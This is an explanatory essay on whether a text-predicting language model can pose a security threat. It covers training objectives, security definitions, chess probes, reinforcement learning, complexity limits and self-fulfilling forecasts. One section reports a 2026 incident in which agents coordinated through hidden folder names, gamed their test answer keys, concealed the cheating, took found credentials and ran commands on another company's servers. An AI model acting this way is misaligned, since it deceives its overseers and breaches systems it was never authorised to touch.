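# Can a Language Model Attack Anyone? The Claim That a Text Predictor Poses No Security Threat

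## What the claim says, and what counts as a threat or an attack

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use them to draft letters, answer questions and write software, and increasingly to operate other programs. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers, journalists and politicians have argued over whether language models endanger anyone's security. A common answer is that they cannot, because they only predict text and so can no more attack somebody than the word suggestions on a phone can.

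That answer combines separate claims about the mathematics of training, how readers behave, what options criminals have and what the word "attack" means. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary from machine learning and computer security.

### What a language model is

A computer first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens and estimates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of alternatives.

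The function contains adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described, had 175 billion of them. Training is the search for good values. A training program feeds the model stretches of existing text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that really came next, and nudges the parameters so as to lower a number called the loss:

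L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, T for the number of tokens in the text, and p for the probability the model assigned to the actual token xₜ given all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token assigned a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, a token assigned 1 in 100 adds 4.6, and a token assigned a probability of 1 adds nothing. Much of the case for harmlessness relies on the fact that the formula has no term for whether the text is true or for what anyone does after reading it.

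A trained model returns only a probability for each possible next token. To produce text, a surrounding program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, a process called sampling. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens.

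Brown and colleagues used the same procedure to set GPT-3 tasks. They began the text with an instruction or with worked examples, typically ten to a hundred (English sentences with their French translations, say), and let the model continue it. Without further training, the model translated, answered questions and did three-digit arithmetic with mixed success, in each case "simply by predicting what comes next".

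In public argument, people use "language model" to mean several different things. A base model has had only the training just described. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, because the web is full of lists of questions. Companies therefore add post-training, which rewards outputs for being preferred or successful rather than for being likely. In one common method, a person picks the better of two candidate answers, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favor answers like the ones people pick. The familiar chatbots are post-trained models. They still produce one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but those probabilities no longer estimate how an existing document would continue.

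An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The program gives the model a text list of commands it can use, such as searching the web, opening a file, running code or sending a message. When the model's output contains one of these commands, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This continues until the task ends or somebody stops it.

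The model is part of a larger system that also includes the sampler, the loop, the tools, the passwords and permissions that come with the tools, and any sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that contains the system. A statement can be true of the model but false of the system. For example, "it only outputs probabilities" describes the model exactly but is a poor description of a program that sends email.

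### Threat, vulnerability, attack, attack surface

Security engineers use the word "threat" for more than enemies. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for federal agencies in 2012, defines a threat as any circumstance or event with the potential to harm an organisation, a person or the nation through an information system. The harm may come through unauthorised access, through the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service.

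NIST's guide lists human error, failing equipment and natural disasters as threat sources, alongside hostile attacks. In its example, a server goes offline. The cause could be a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an administrative mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. The event is the same in all five cases, but only the first two are intentional. The guide defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit, and NIST looks for such weaknesses in an organisation's governance as well as in its software.

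"Attack" is a narrower term than "threat". *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference document for internet engineers also known as RFC 4949, defines an attack as "an intentional act by which an entity attempts to evade security services" and violate a system's security policy. A threat may be intentional or accidental. So may a "threat action", which is any occurrence in which a threat becomes real and a system's security suffers. A breach that nobody intended is therefore a threat action but not an attack. The glossary also records a stricter usage of "threat", which covers only a hostile entity's combined ability and intent to do damage.

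Other authors draw the lines elsewhere. For Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, a threat is an adversary who is both motivated and able to exploit a vulnerability, and an attack is the means of exploiting it. They make this precise by treating the system and its adversary as state machines, that is, as sets of possible states with rules for moving between them. A vulnerability is then a gap between what the system does and what its designers intended:

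Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

Beh is the set of all possible sequences of a machine's behaviour. For example, a program may be meant to process inputs of up to 512 characters and reject anything longer. If the programmer forgets the length check, a longer input can contain instructions that the program then runs. An attack is a sequence of actions that uses at least one such gap between intended and actual behaviour and ends in a state that satisfies the adversary's goal.

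A language model could be a threat under NIST's definition without having any intentions, but Howard and colleagues' definition would require it to have a motive. Shirey's main definition of a threat doesn't require intention, though his definition of an attack does. Someone who says that a language model "isn't a threat" may have any of these definitions in mind. NIST's is the better default here because people who depend on a server lose the same service whatever took it down. It also leaves open whether "attack" is ever the right word for what a model does.

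The last security term is attack surface. To compare versions of Windows, Howard and colleagues counted opportunities for attack rather than bugs, because a count of known bugs misses the unknown ones. They grouped these opportunities along three dimensions: the targets on a system and the resources that help an attacker reach them, communication channels and protocols, and access rights. Using twenty features, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts, they found that Windows Server 2003 in its default state was much less exposed than its predecessors.

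*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) formalized the idea as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩. M is the set of methods through which data enters or leaves the system, C is the set of channels an attacker can connect through, and I is the set of untrusted data items, such as files that an outsider can write and the system later reads. Each method, channel or data item counts for more if it allows more damage, and for less if an attacker needs more effort to reach it. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) later presented the approach in a software engineering journal. A large attack surface means that any flaws in the system are easier to reach and do more damage, but it doesn't imply that there are many flaws.

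By this measure, a bare model on an isolated machine has a small attack surface, with only text going in and text coming out. Connecting it to a mailbox and a browser makes the surface larger. Every tool that reads becomes an entry point, every tool that sends becomes an exit point, and any web page or message that a stranger can write is an untrusted data item.

Kirschenbaum (2026), in *In the AI Era, Language is Now an Attack Surface*, extends the term "attack surface" to ordinary language. He draws a comparison with John Draper, who got free calls around 1970 by blowing a toy whistle from a cereal box into a telephone. The network carried voices and switching commands on the same line, and the whistle's 2600-hertz tone happened to be a command. Kirschenbaum worries that, with agents, every spoken or written sentence may likewise be able to act as a command. In this wider usage, the attack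 surface includes the points where someone can make a system cause harm as well as those where the system can suffer harm.

### Who makes the claim

The economist Noah Smith set out the claim at length in his newsletter, Noahpinion, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he argued that there was no plausible mechanism by which large language models (LLMs) could end humanity. He thought people who feared this were applying worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine able to do everything humans can do, but better. People judge a stranger's intelligence by conversation, he argued, because in humans fluent talk comes with the ability to plan and to tell fact from fiction. He compared making the same inference about LLMs to the gag with a fake hand in a sleeve, where everyone assumes there is an arm.

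He added that LLMs do nothing until a human prompts them. As far as he could see, one left running all day would just produce a lot of text. He also discussed a scenario associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which AI systems steal money from a bank, trick a laboratory into building a germ and pay somebody to release it. He replied that LLMs could do very little of this, and that they could not deal with a banking system unless engineers built and trained them for exactly that.

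Smith then considered how humanity might die out. For a chatbot to start a nuclear war, he argued, someone would have to ask it whether to launch or connect the missiles to its output, and anyone foolish enough to do that could start the war without a chatbot. He wrote that robots do not act by reading text. A chatbot might teach terrorists to build a weapon, but it would have learned the method from the web, books or papers, where they could also find it with a determined search. Smith granted that terrorists might succeed twice as fast with a chatbot, but he doubted that this would affect humanity's survival.

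Smith found persuasion harder to dismiss. He allowed that a model might in principle talk people into destroying themselves. But he argued that cults, despots and depression already do that, so weapons that one persuasive voice can set off are unsafe with or without AI. He also argued that a rogue model would have to make the destruction of humanity one of its first misdeeds, because anything smaller would put people on their guard. Smith, who changed his mind in 2026, made this argument only about LLMs and conceded that AGI "might indeed kill us all".

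Yann LeCun argues mainly from the technology's limits. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and his company, AMI Labs, is developing a rival kind of system. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying in April that language systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" and are helpless when it comes to the physical world. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that at Sciences Po in Paris in September, he questioned whether LLMs are even capable of endangering humanity and called them "très limités" (very limited).

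Between May and July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that the agents had done what people asked of them, that the sandboxes "were leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents were "totally preventable". But he does not think the technology is harmless. He had earlier said at Brown that it "might be dangerous" for agents to act when they cannot foresee the results of their actions.

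The claim filled opinion pages that autumn because of the break-in and because Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Much of the commentary focused on the people behind AI rather than the machines. The L.A. Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says, "Nothing AI does happens entirely on its own." It cites researchers at RAND, a policy institute, who studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering as routes to extinction. They could not rule extinction out, but found that all three routes require human action.

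Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, rejects the word "hacking" for what OpenAI's agents did and says the company had not properly restricted them. The episode involved more than 1,200 agents. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to a popular account of it that spoke of conspiracy and sacrifice, because she thinks such words distract from the failures of the people at OpenAI. A columnist at the Irish site TechCentral.ie goes further, writing that AI "cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind".

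### The argument in five premises

These writers agree on a mood more than on an argument. Put together, though, their reasons do form one:

1. The model only predicts text, which limits what it can do.
2. A predictor has no stake in what its text brings about.
3. Text changes nothing until a human chooses to act on it.
4. Anyone who would misuse the model could do the same harm without it.
5. An attack needs an intention, and the system has none.

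A further step in the argument is that these limits are inherent to this kind of system, so later language models will have them too.

The premise that the model only predicts text is about capability, meaning what a system can do if it tries or if someone makes it try. Smith's point about the missing arm and LeCun's remark about helplessness are also about capability. The TechCentral.ie columnist says LLMs have no reasoning, memory or model of the world, and likens them to the cut-up technique, in which an author cuts up existing text and hopes the rearranged pieces make sense. Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, discusses the popular phrase "glorified auto-complete". He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's retort that people are also next-word predictors when they speak, but doubts that linguists would agree.

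Having no stake is a matter of propensity, or what a system tends to do unprompted. This premise could hold even if the first failed, since an extremely able predictor might still have no reason to push the world one way or another. The writer Andrew Brown passes on a related argument in *Screaming in a windowless van*. Before today's language models, engineers could teach a machine to "want" something fairly directly, by giving it a goal and letting it play through tens of millions of trials. Whatever brought it closer to the goal shaped its policy, the part that selects its actions, and one might call that policy its motivation. According to the argument, the people who now run AI companies learned their trade in that period and still think of AI in those terms. The implication is that a program that has learned only to lower the loss on existing text has nothing comparable to that motivation.

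The claim that text is inert until a human acts means that a person stands between every output and its effects. The clearest example is Smith's launch officer, who must type the question and then obey the reply. The L.A. Times column cites a similar finding from RAND, that each route to extinction needs human action, but this finding doesn't depend on the output being text.

The premise about misuse is that the model gives no uplift, where uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available. On this premise, bad people will use language models, but their victims will end up no worse off than if those people had used a search engine and a library.

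The premise about intention is partly a definition, which Shirey's glossary supports, and partly a claim about minds. Commentators in 2026 also use it to argue that if the system intended nothing, people must be responsible for a break-in, which is the point Olson and Higgins most want to make.

Extending the claim to future systems makes it an impossibility claim, meaning a claim that systems of a given kind can never do something. It holds only if the limits come from the kind of system rather than from the state of the art in a particular year, and if the systems that companies build next are still of that kind. LeCun asserts the first condition when he says that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Smith was more careful. He allowed that teams of engineers might one day combine enough abilities to make an AGI, but he declined to call the result an LLM. Some of his readers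 objected that people in AI safety were worried about later systems, and that almost none of them feared the chatbots of 2023.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

People draw conclusions of quite different strength from these premises, and they do not always notice when they slide from one to another.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | Who comes closest to it |
|---|---|---|
| No harm at all | Limited ability, no stake, a human must act, no uplift | The "glorified auto-complete" slogan |
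| No harm without a human wrongdoer | If "wrongdoer" means a malicious person: limited ability, no stake, a human must act. If it includes careless people: no intention, plus the assumption that proper care would have prevented the harm | L.A. Times, TechCentral.ie, Higgins, Olson, LeCun on the incidents of 2026 |
| No catastrophe | Limited ability or a human must act, together with no uplift towards the very worst harms | Smith in 2023, LeCun, Prospect |

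The claim that a language model does no harm at all requires ruling out every way it could cause harm. If a human must always act on the text, the model cannot cause harm through machines alone. But that human may be a criminal, so the model must also give criminals no uplift. Or the human may be an innocent reader. A predictor with no stake will not set out to mislead that reader, but it could still give ruinous advice by mistake, so its ability must be limited enough that even its mistakes are harmless. All four premises must hold without exception, though the one about intention adds nothing, because unintended harm is still harm. Smith, LeCun and the columnists of 2026 do not make a claim this strong.

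The middle version does not need the premise about uplift. It is consistent with models helping criminals a great deal, since each such case has a human wrongdoer. What else it needs depends on who counts as a wrongdoer. If only malicious people count, a single accident in which no one acted maliciously refutes the claim. Most of the writers in 2026 also count careless people, such as engineers who built a bad sandbox or managers who left agents to run unattended. This makes the claim much easier to defend, but it changes the question from whether the program is a threat to who is to blame for a breach. Even if the engineers are to blame for a leaky sandbox, the program inside it carried out the breach, and by NIST's definition that program can be a threat however negligent its owners were.

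The weakest version denies only the largest harms. Ball accepts that AI in the wrong hands could disrupt essential parts of the internet, spread disinformation and perhaps even help somebody build a biological weapon, but he rejects the story in which it eliminates everyone. A defender of this version needs something to stop the system from causing harm on that scale, either a limit on its abilities or a human who must agree. The premise about uplift must also hold for the few weapons that could kill that many people. Smith made all of these arguments and added his point about early warning.

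There are other arguments for the same conclusion. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, thinks that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have comparably powerful AI systems on their own side. He expects the real danger to come from humans who use AI against one another. His argument doesn't depend on the limits of text prediction, so it would stand even if all five premises were false. Michael Vermeer of RAND, quoted in the L.A. Times column, instead criticizes predictions of extinction, which he calls "prophecies" because each rests on assumptions that nobody can test. If he is right, the forecasters have not made their case, but that doesn't show that a catastrophe cannot happen.

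## Whether "it only predicts text" limits what a model can do

The first premise is a conclusion about a model's abilities based on how it was trained. But the loss doesn't specify how a model should compute its probabilities, and training keeps whatever internal computation lowers the loss. If doing arithmetic makes the next token easier to predict, training will favor parameters that do arithmetic.

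In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares training a model to predict text with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person working out a sum isn't thinking about either. The comparison shows that training a model only to predict text doesn't necessarily limit it to that, but researchers still have to examine a model to learn which abilities it has acquired.

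### What a model learns from chess records

Chess records are a good test because anyone can check what the text is about. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small models on 16 million human games written in the usual notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). The models were trained only to predict the next character, and were given no rules or picture of the board. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't reciting games it had seen.

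Whether "Nf3" can come next depends on where the knights are, which may depend on a capture thirty moves earlier, so keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict the text. Karvonen tested for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts what stands on each square from the model's internal activations. The probe was right about 99.6% of squares in games it had not seen, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network.

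A probe alone can't show that the model uses the information. So Karvonen altered the activations to erase a piece that the model was about to move, and left the written record unchanged. The share of the model's next moves that were legal on the board without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92%. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) had found a similarly editable internal board in a model trained on the game Othello.

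Karvonen's model also estimated how good the players were, since weak and strong players choose different moves. When games began with twenty random moves, it won only 16.7% of them. Adding a "high skill" vector to its activations raised its win rate to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests the model may have taken the random opening as a sign of weak players and so predicted weak play. If so, a predictor's ordinary output can understate its ability.

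The record of a chess game completely determines the position on the board, and few other texts specify their subject so fully. Still, the experiment refutes the general claim that a system trained on text can learn only surface patterns in that text.

### Why human ability is not the ceiling

A weaker form of the premise is that a model trained on human writing can at best match the humans who wrote it. Yudkowsky disputes this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. One line might be "8051, 83, 97". The writer chose 83 and 97 and multiplied them, which is easy. A predictor reading from left to right gets 8051 first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

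Being able to factor the product lowers a model's loss. A model that can predict only that a two-digit prime comes next, and gives each of the 21 possibilities the same probability, adds about 3.0 to the loss. A model that can factor adds almost nothing. The gap would remain with primes of hundreds of digits, where factoring the product is beyond human ability. Yudkowsky's other examples, the results section of a scientific paper and a news story about events no one could have foreseen, are less artificial.

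This shows that the training objective doesn't limit a model to human level, but not that training will get a model past that level. Yudkowsky says that GPT models won't factor large numbers this way. Readers objected to his statement that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", because a person's own goals can also require more than human ability. He accepted the milder reading, that prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level.

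Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models only on games by players rated below a chosen limit. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the researchers set the sampling temperature close to zero. The models outplayed their training data because a low temperature works as a kind of majority vote. If 40% of players find the right move in a position and the rest scatter over a dozen different mistakes, the model picks the right move nearly every time.

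A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, which the authors attribute to less variety in its data. They also prove that, in their idealized setting, a model that exactly reproduces the average of its experts cannot beat the best of them. This is consistent with the example of the primes, because the theorem counts whoever wrote "83" after "8051" as an expert at factoring, even though that person only multiplied two primes to get 8051.

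### How reinforcement learning changes the objective

The arguments so far concern base models, but companies now train models beyond that stage. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University as saying that predicting human text built the first ChatGPT but no longer drives progress. The newer method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks that a program can check and training strengthens whatever worked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such training as central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026.

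The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published its procedure. Leaving out a second reward for correct formatting, it works like this:

1. The training program takes a question, such as a competition mathematics problem, and samples 16 complete answers from the current model.
2. A checker marks each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. In the simplest scheme, the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
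3. The program compares each answer with the rest of its group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where std is the standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in answers with a positive A more likely and those in answers with a negative A less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, A is about 1.73 for each correct answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that question.

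The quantity that training tries to raise is now

J(θ) = E over questions x [ E over answers y from the model [ r ] ]

which is the average reward over the questions and over the model's own answers. Unlike the loss for a base model, this average doesn't depend on matching an existing document. During this training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although nobody had shown it worked solutions at this stage.

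This training makes the model more likely to produce tokens that lead to success, so "only predicts" describes the form of the output and the first stage of training. The checker marks only the result. As Toner points out, a model can also get its reward by gaming the tests, and training then strengthens that behaviour too.

Researchers disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning adds. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. The reinforced models did better with one try, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its reinforced version within 128 tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes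 good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. It finds that models trained with reinforcement learning outperform their base models at every k when the reasoning must also be correct. Yue and colleagues had already checked the base model's reasoning by hand on 25 very hard problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

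Two studies from 2026 continue the dispute. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a small artificial set of symbol-rewriting puzzles in which they could check every step. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 tries per problem, while the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve such problems within 16 tries. It had learned to combine several legal steps into one. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared twenty released models with their starting points and found that the improvements were mostly in how often they finished within the length limit or answered correctly. Solving problems that the starting models could not solve added at most 2.1 percentage points to a score.

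Yang's largest model has 32 billion parameters, so these results don't settle what the biggest companies get from far larger training runs. But if Yue and colleagues are right, a model trained only to predict text already had the ability, so their sceptical result doesn't support the premise that text prediction limits what a model can do. Greater reliability also matters a great deal for an agent, because its task may have many steps. If each of twenty steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 12% of the time, compared with about 82% if each step succeeds 99% of the time.

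### What the theorems rule out

Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, have proven limits. The best known applies to a single pass, in which the model reads its input once and answers immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) show in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that every problem a transformer can solve this way belongs to a class called TC⁰. Circuits of threshold gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. A threshold gate checks whether the number of 1s among its inputs is at least, or at most, a set number. Roughly, a single pass can perform many steps in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

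The proof assumes log precision, so for an input of n tokens the model's internal numbers have on the order of log n bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) places transformers in the same class even with far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, then a single pass cannot solve every system of linear equations exactly. Most theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller, though nobody has proved it.

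The result concerns exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve short cases. As Merrill and Sabharwal note, it also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, and every chatbot does this.

They took up this case in a later paper. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, let the model write t(n) intermediate tokens before answering and proved that

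TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), up to logarithmic factors on the right.

TIME(t(n)) is the class of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in about t(n) steps on an input of length n. CoT(t(n)) is the class that a transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens. CoT(t(n)) contains TIME(t(n)) because each written token can record one step of the machine, and later passes can look it up. With a logarithmic number of tokens, the model gains little. With polynomially many, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class a Turing machine solves in polynomial time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that raising the number of steps from r(n) to r(n)¹⁺ᵉ, for any e above 0, always lets the model solve problems it could not solve before, provided r(n) is at least n and reasonably well behaved.

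The left half assumes small changes to the standard design and an idealized form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. It also shows only that suitable parameters exist. Training may never produce them, and a very long chain may require too much computation to run.

The single-pass limit rules out an attack only if the attack requires solving a problem outside TC⁰ exactly, on long inputs, without any intermediate writing. Writing a fraudulent letter doesn't require that. An agent makes thousands of passes and can use an ordinary program to solve linear equations. The limit at P matters more. If cryptographers' usual assumptions hold, no transformer with a feasible number of steps will break a sound cipher directly. But human attackers face the same limit, and they usually look for a way around the cipher. OpenAI's agents did too in July 2026.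 According to the Hindustan Times, one of them found working login credentials for Hugging Face.

Another theorem concerns false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare producing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. They turn the model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. For a base model they prove

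err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false and err_judge is how often the judge is wrong on an even mix of valid statements and errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the chosen cut-off. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a judge that never saw it in training can only toss a coin. Err_judge is then near one half, |V|/|E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates, and nearly every date the model gives will be wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the authors expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

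The proof assumes error-free training data, and errors in the data would only increase the model's error rate. It sets a minimum error rate only for a well-calibrated model, which ordinary pretraining tends to produce. Kalai and colleagues stress that these errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes them.

They argue that such errors survive post-training because of how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. They propose that tests deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than t confident. At t = 0.9, the deduction would be nine points.

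None of this limits how often a model can succeed at tasks that do follow patterns, such as writing code. False statements aren't reassuring for security either, because a confident wrong answer that leads an administrator to delete the wrong files is also a threat under NIST's definition.

### Can an unreliable system attack?

Someone might accept all this and reply that a system that fails most of the time is no danger. But an attacker often needs to succeed only once. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

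1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 tries and 99.3% in 500. Copies of a program can make those 500 tries in parallel.

The formula can also greatly overestimate how many problems a model will solve. In the experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, the base model solved 11.25% of the 80 test problems within 64 tries. If every problem had been equally hard and every try independent, it should have solved about 85% within 1,024 tries. It solved 17.5%, because some problems had a success rate at or near zero and more tries did not help with those.

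The same goes for targets. An average success rate of 1% may mean that one attack in a hundred succeeds against every system, or that every attack succeeds against one system in a hundred and none succeed against the rest. In the second case, 500 tries against a single company's system have only a 1% chance of success, but if an attacker makes one try against each of 500 companies, at least one will probably succeed.

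Failed attempts may also expose the attacker. Suppose defenders notice each failed try with probability d and then shut the attacker out for good. Even an attacker who never gives up then succeeds with probability p / (p + (1 − p)d), which is about 17% when p is 1% and d is 5%. Account lockouts and alert staff therefore protect far better against an unreliable attacker than the formula without detection implies. They do nothing against someone who practises on a private copy of the target's software, where defenders can't see the failures.

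The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. This is easy with a stolen password, which can be tested by trying to log in. If a model offers 500 designs for a weapon and one is sound, somebody still has to find out which, perhaps through slow and expensive laboratory work. Unreliability therefore does offer protection where attempts are few, expensive or hard to check. In much of computing, however, an attacker can make many attempts at little expense and easily check the results.

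### LeCun's objection: no planning without a world model

The sceptics' best reply is LeCun's technical argument. According to Brown University's report of his April lecture, he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A machine with such a model can plan by comparing possible actions before it tries any of them. He holds that almost none of today's agents can make such predictions, and that text alone won't teach them to. In his view, they would need to learn from video, sensors and other noisy data that language-model developers tend to ignore.

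Karvonen's chess model is a small counterexample to any claim that text prediction can't produce a model of a world. It represents the current board position in a form that a linear probe can read. But LeCun is talking about physical reality, most of which is missing from text, and the chess result is little evidence about that.

The events of June and July 2026 are a harder test. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's agents had no tool for talking to one another, so they left messages in the names of empty folders. Within a day of gathering, they had worked out how the system behind their tests generated its answer keys. They then spent days building a way to hide this. In July, one agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and the next day another was running its own commands on the company's production servers. These systems could carry a plan through many dependent steps on unfamiliar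 computers.

One detail supports LeCun. The agents hid their cheating because they expected a human scorer to read their transcripts, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI used no such scorer. The agents were wrong about the consequences of their actions, but that did not stop them from breaking in.

Poor foresight did not prevent the attack, partly because computer commands return results quickly. An agent that can't predict what a command will do can often run it, read the result and try something else. Trial and error then partly replaces the prediction that LeCun assigns to a world model. It is much less useful in a laboratory or a factory, where a single trial may take days and a mistake can ruin the equipment, so his objection still mostly holds there.

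## Whether a pure predictor would ever steer its readers

The second premise in the argument that a text predictor is harmless is that it has no stake in the effects of its text. A base model is the fairest test of this premise. Chatbots are a poor test because they are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for something other than accurate prediction.

People who defend the premise mean a myopic predictor, which makes each prediction as accurate as it can regardless of the prediction's effects. The question is whether training on text produces such a predictor and, if so, whether its output would be safe to read.

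### Why past text gives no reward for influence

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "Depositors stayed calm." After "Depositors stayed", the model gives "away" a probability of 90% and "calm" only 2%. The training program then adjusts the model to make "calm" more likely. The model's prediction doesn't change the next word in the document. The program also feeds the model the document's words rather than the model's guesses, so the model can't use its early guesses to make later words easier to predict.

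An alarming prediction therefore gains nothing by being alarming. Nobody reads it, and the author finished the document before training began.

This is a good argument, but it shows only that training doesn't reward influence, which leaves open how the model will behave once people read its output. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein (2023) point out that past records contain no case of the model's own prediction changing the outcome. Two predictors could therefore do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. One might predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, while the other looks for an answer that stays accurate after people have read it. Hudson and Treutlein call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it ignores all of its own influence. They think such a predictor would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default,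 and they know of no way to train one.

They are more hopeful about a weaker property, which they call myopia: the predictor treats each question separately and doesn't distort one answer to make later questions easier. They find it plausible that ordinary training produces this. But a predictor with only this kind of myopia could still choose a self-fulfilling forecast.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

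Levmore (2026) remarks in *Capital Markets and Oracles* that icebergs do not respond to a captain's warning. Depositors do respond to warnings about their bank, and the sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run to illustrate the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" when he coined it in 1948.

Suppose a widely trusted model publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run this month. If it publishes 10%, most depositors shrug, and a run follows 10% of the time. If it publishes 99%, nearly everyone hurries to withdraw, and a run follows 99% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate. When a forecast matches the true probability p, its expected log loss is

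−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected loss is 0.325 nats for the 10% forecast and 0.056 for the 99% forecast (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The 99% forecast scores better because it makes the outcome nearly certain. Whether a model would learn to prefer it depends on what is scored during training. Assume that a bank has a 10% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast about it.

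| How people train the model | Outcomes that determine the score | Forecast that training favors |
|---|---|---|
| On past records | Those of banks that the model's forecasts never touched | 10%, since 99% would have an expected loss of 4.15 |
| By retraining it on what followed its published forecasts | Those that the previous forecast helped to cause | Either, depending on where the model starts |
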